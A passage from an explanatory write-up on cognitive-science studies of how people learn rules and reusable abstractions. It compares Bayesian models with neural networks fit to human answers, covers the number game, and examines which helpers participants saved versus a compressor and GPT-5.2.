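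| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | −79,023 |
| Network that imitates the simplified version | −77,250 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | −106,926 |
| Network that imitates it, then learns from people's answers | −69,424 |

The network trained only on people's answers did worst by far, so the Bayesian model supplied useful information about how people learn. This doesn't show that people use the Bayesian model's primitives, because Gemma predicted people's answers well after learning from ordinary text. But a small network with limited human data needed some source of prior knowledge.

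The improvement from the final stage shows that the Bayesian model was also systematically inaccurate. Lake and colleagues found the rules that best matched each network's answers, and the tuned network's rules contained an average of 2.2 fewer function calls than the untuned network's. For example, when the correct rule was "the largest blue object in the set", both people and the tuned network partly accepted other blue objects. People may therefore have a stronger preference for simple rules than the one built into the Bayesian model.

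A simpler experiment shows why such errors matter when comparing primitives. In the *number game*, people see a few numbers from a hidden program and judge which others it would produce. After 66 and 78, the standard Bayesian model strongly favours "multiples of 6", while people's answers fit "even numbers" better. When Lake and colleagues tuned the model's prior for each of its 5,084 hypotheses, its correlation with people's answers rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. When they also tuned how each hypothesis generates numbers, the correlation rose to 0.78, close to the tuned network's 0.81.

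Most of the error therefore came from the assumed link between rules and examples, not from the prior over rules. A researcher who compared languages while keeping that link fixed could choose the wrong primitives because they happened to compensate for the link's error.

### Learners that add to their primitives

The method also assumes that the primitives stay the same during the experiment, but learners can create new ones. In the pattern-building experiments of Hernandez Cano and colleagues, 58 of the 60 participants saved at least one helper for later use. Later patterns were longer when written in the original primitives, but participants still built them in roughly three to five steps. A researcher who kept using the original primitives would overestimate how complex these patterns were for the participants.

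The experiments also tested whether people choose the abstractions that compress best. The compressor in the study scored a helper by its size multiplied by the number of solutions that contained it. Suppose one helper has five parts and appears in two past solutions, for a score of 10, while another has four parts and appears in one, for a score of 4. If the second will also appear in the solutions to three of the next tasks and the first in none, the second scores 16 over the whole sequence and the first still scores 10. A learner who expects this should save the second helper.

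This would explain why people's helpers did better than the compressor's when groups of tasks shared a hidden part. The researchers also used helpers written by GPT-5.2 to represent a general preference for natural-looking patterns. In both experiments, people's helpers compressed the whole sequence better than GPT-5.2's, so such a preference doesn't fully explain people's choices either.

The comparison may slightly favour people, because pooling the most common helpers across 30 participants filters out individual mistakes, while the compressor produced only one library. The researchers did not build a model that predicts future tasks, so they have stronger evidence against the compressor than for their own explanation. If other agents choose abstractions the way these participants did, a library learner applied to their past behaviour could list fragments they never stored and miss ones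 they had saved for later.
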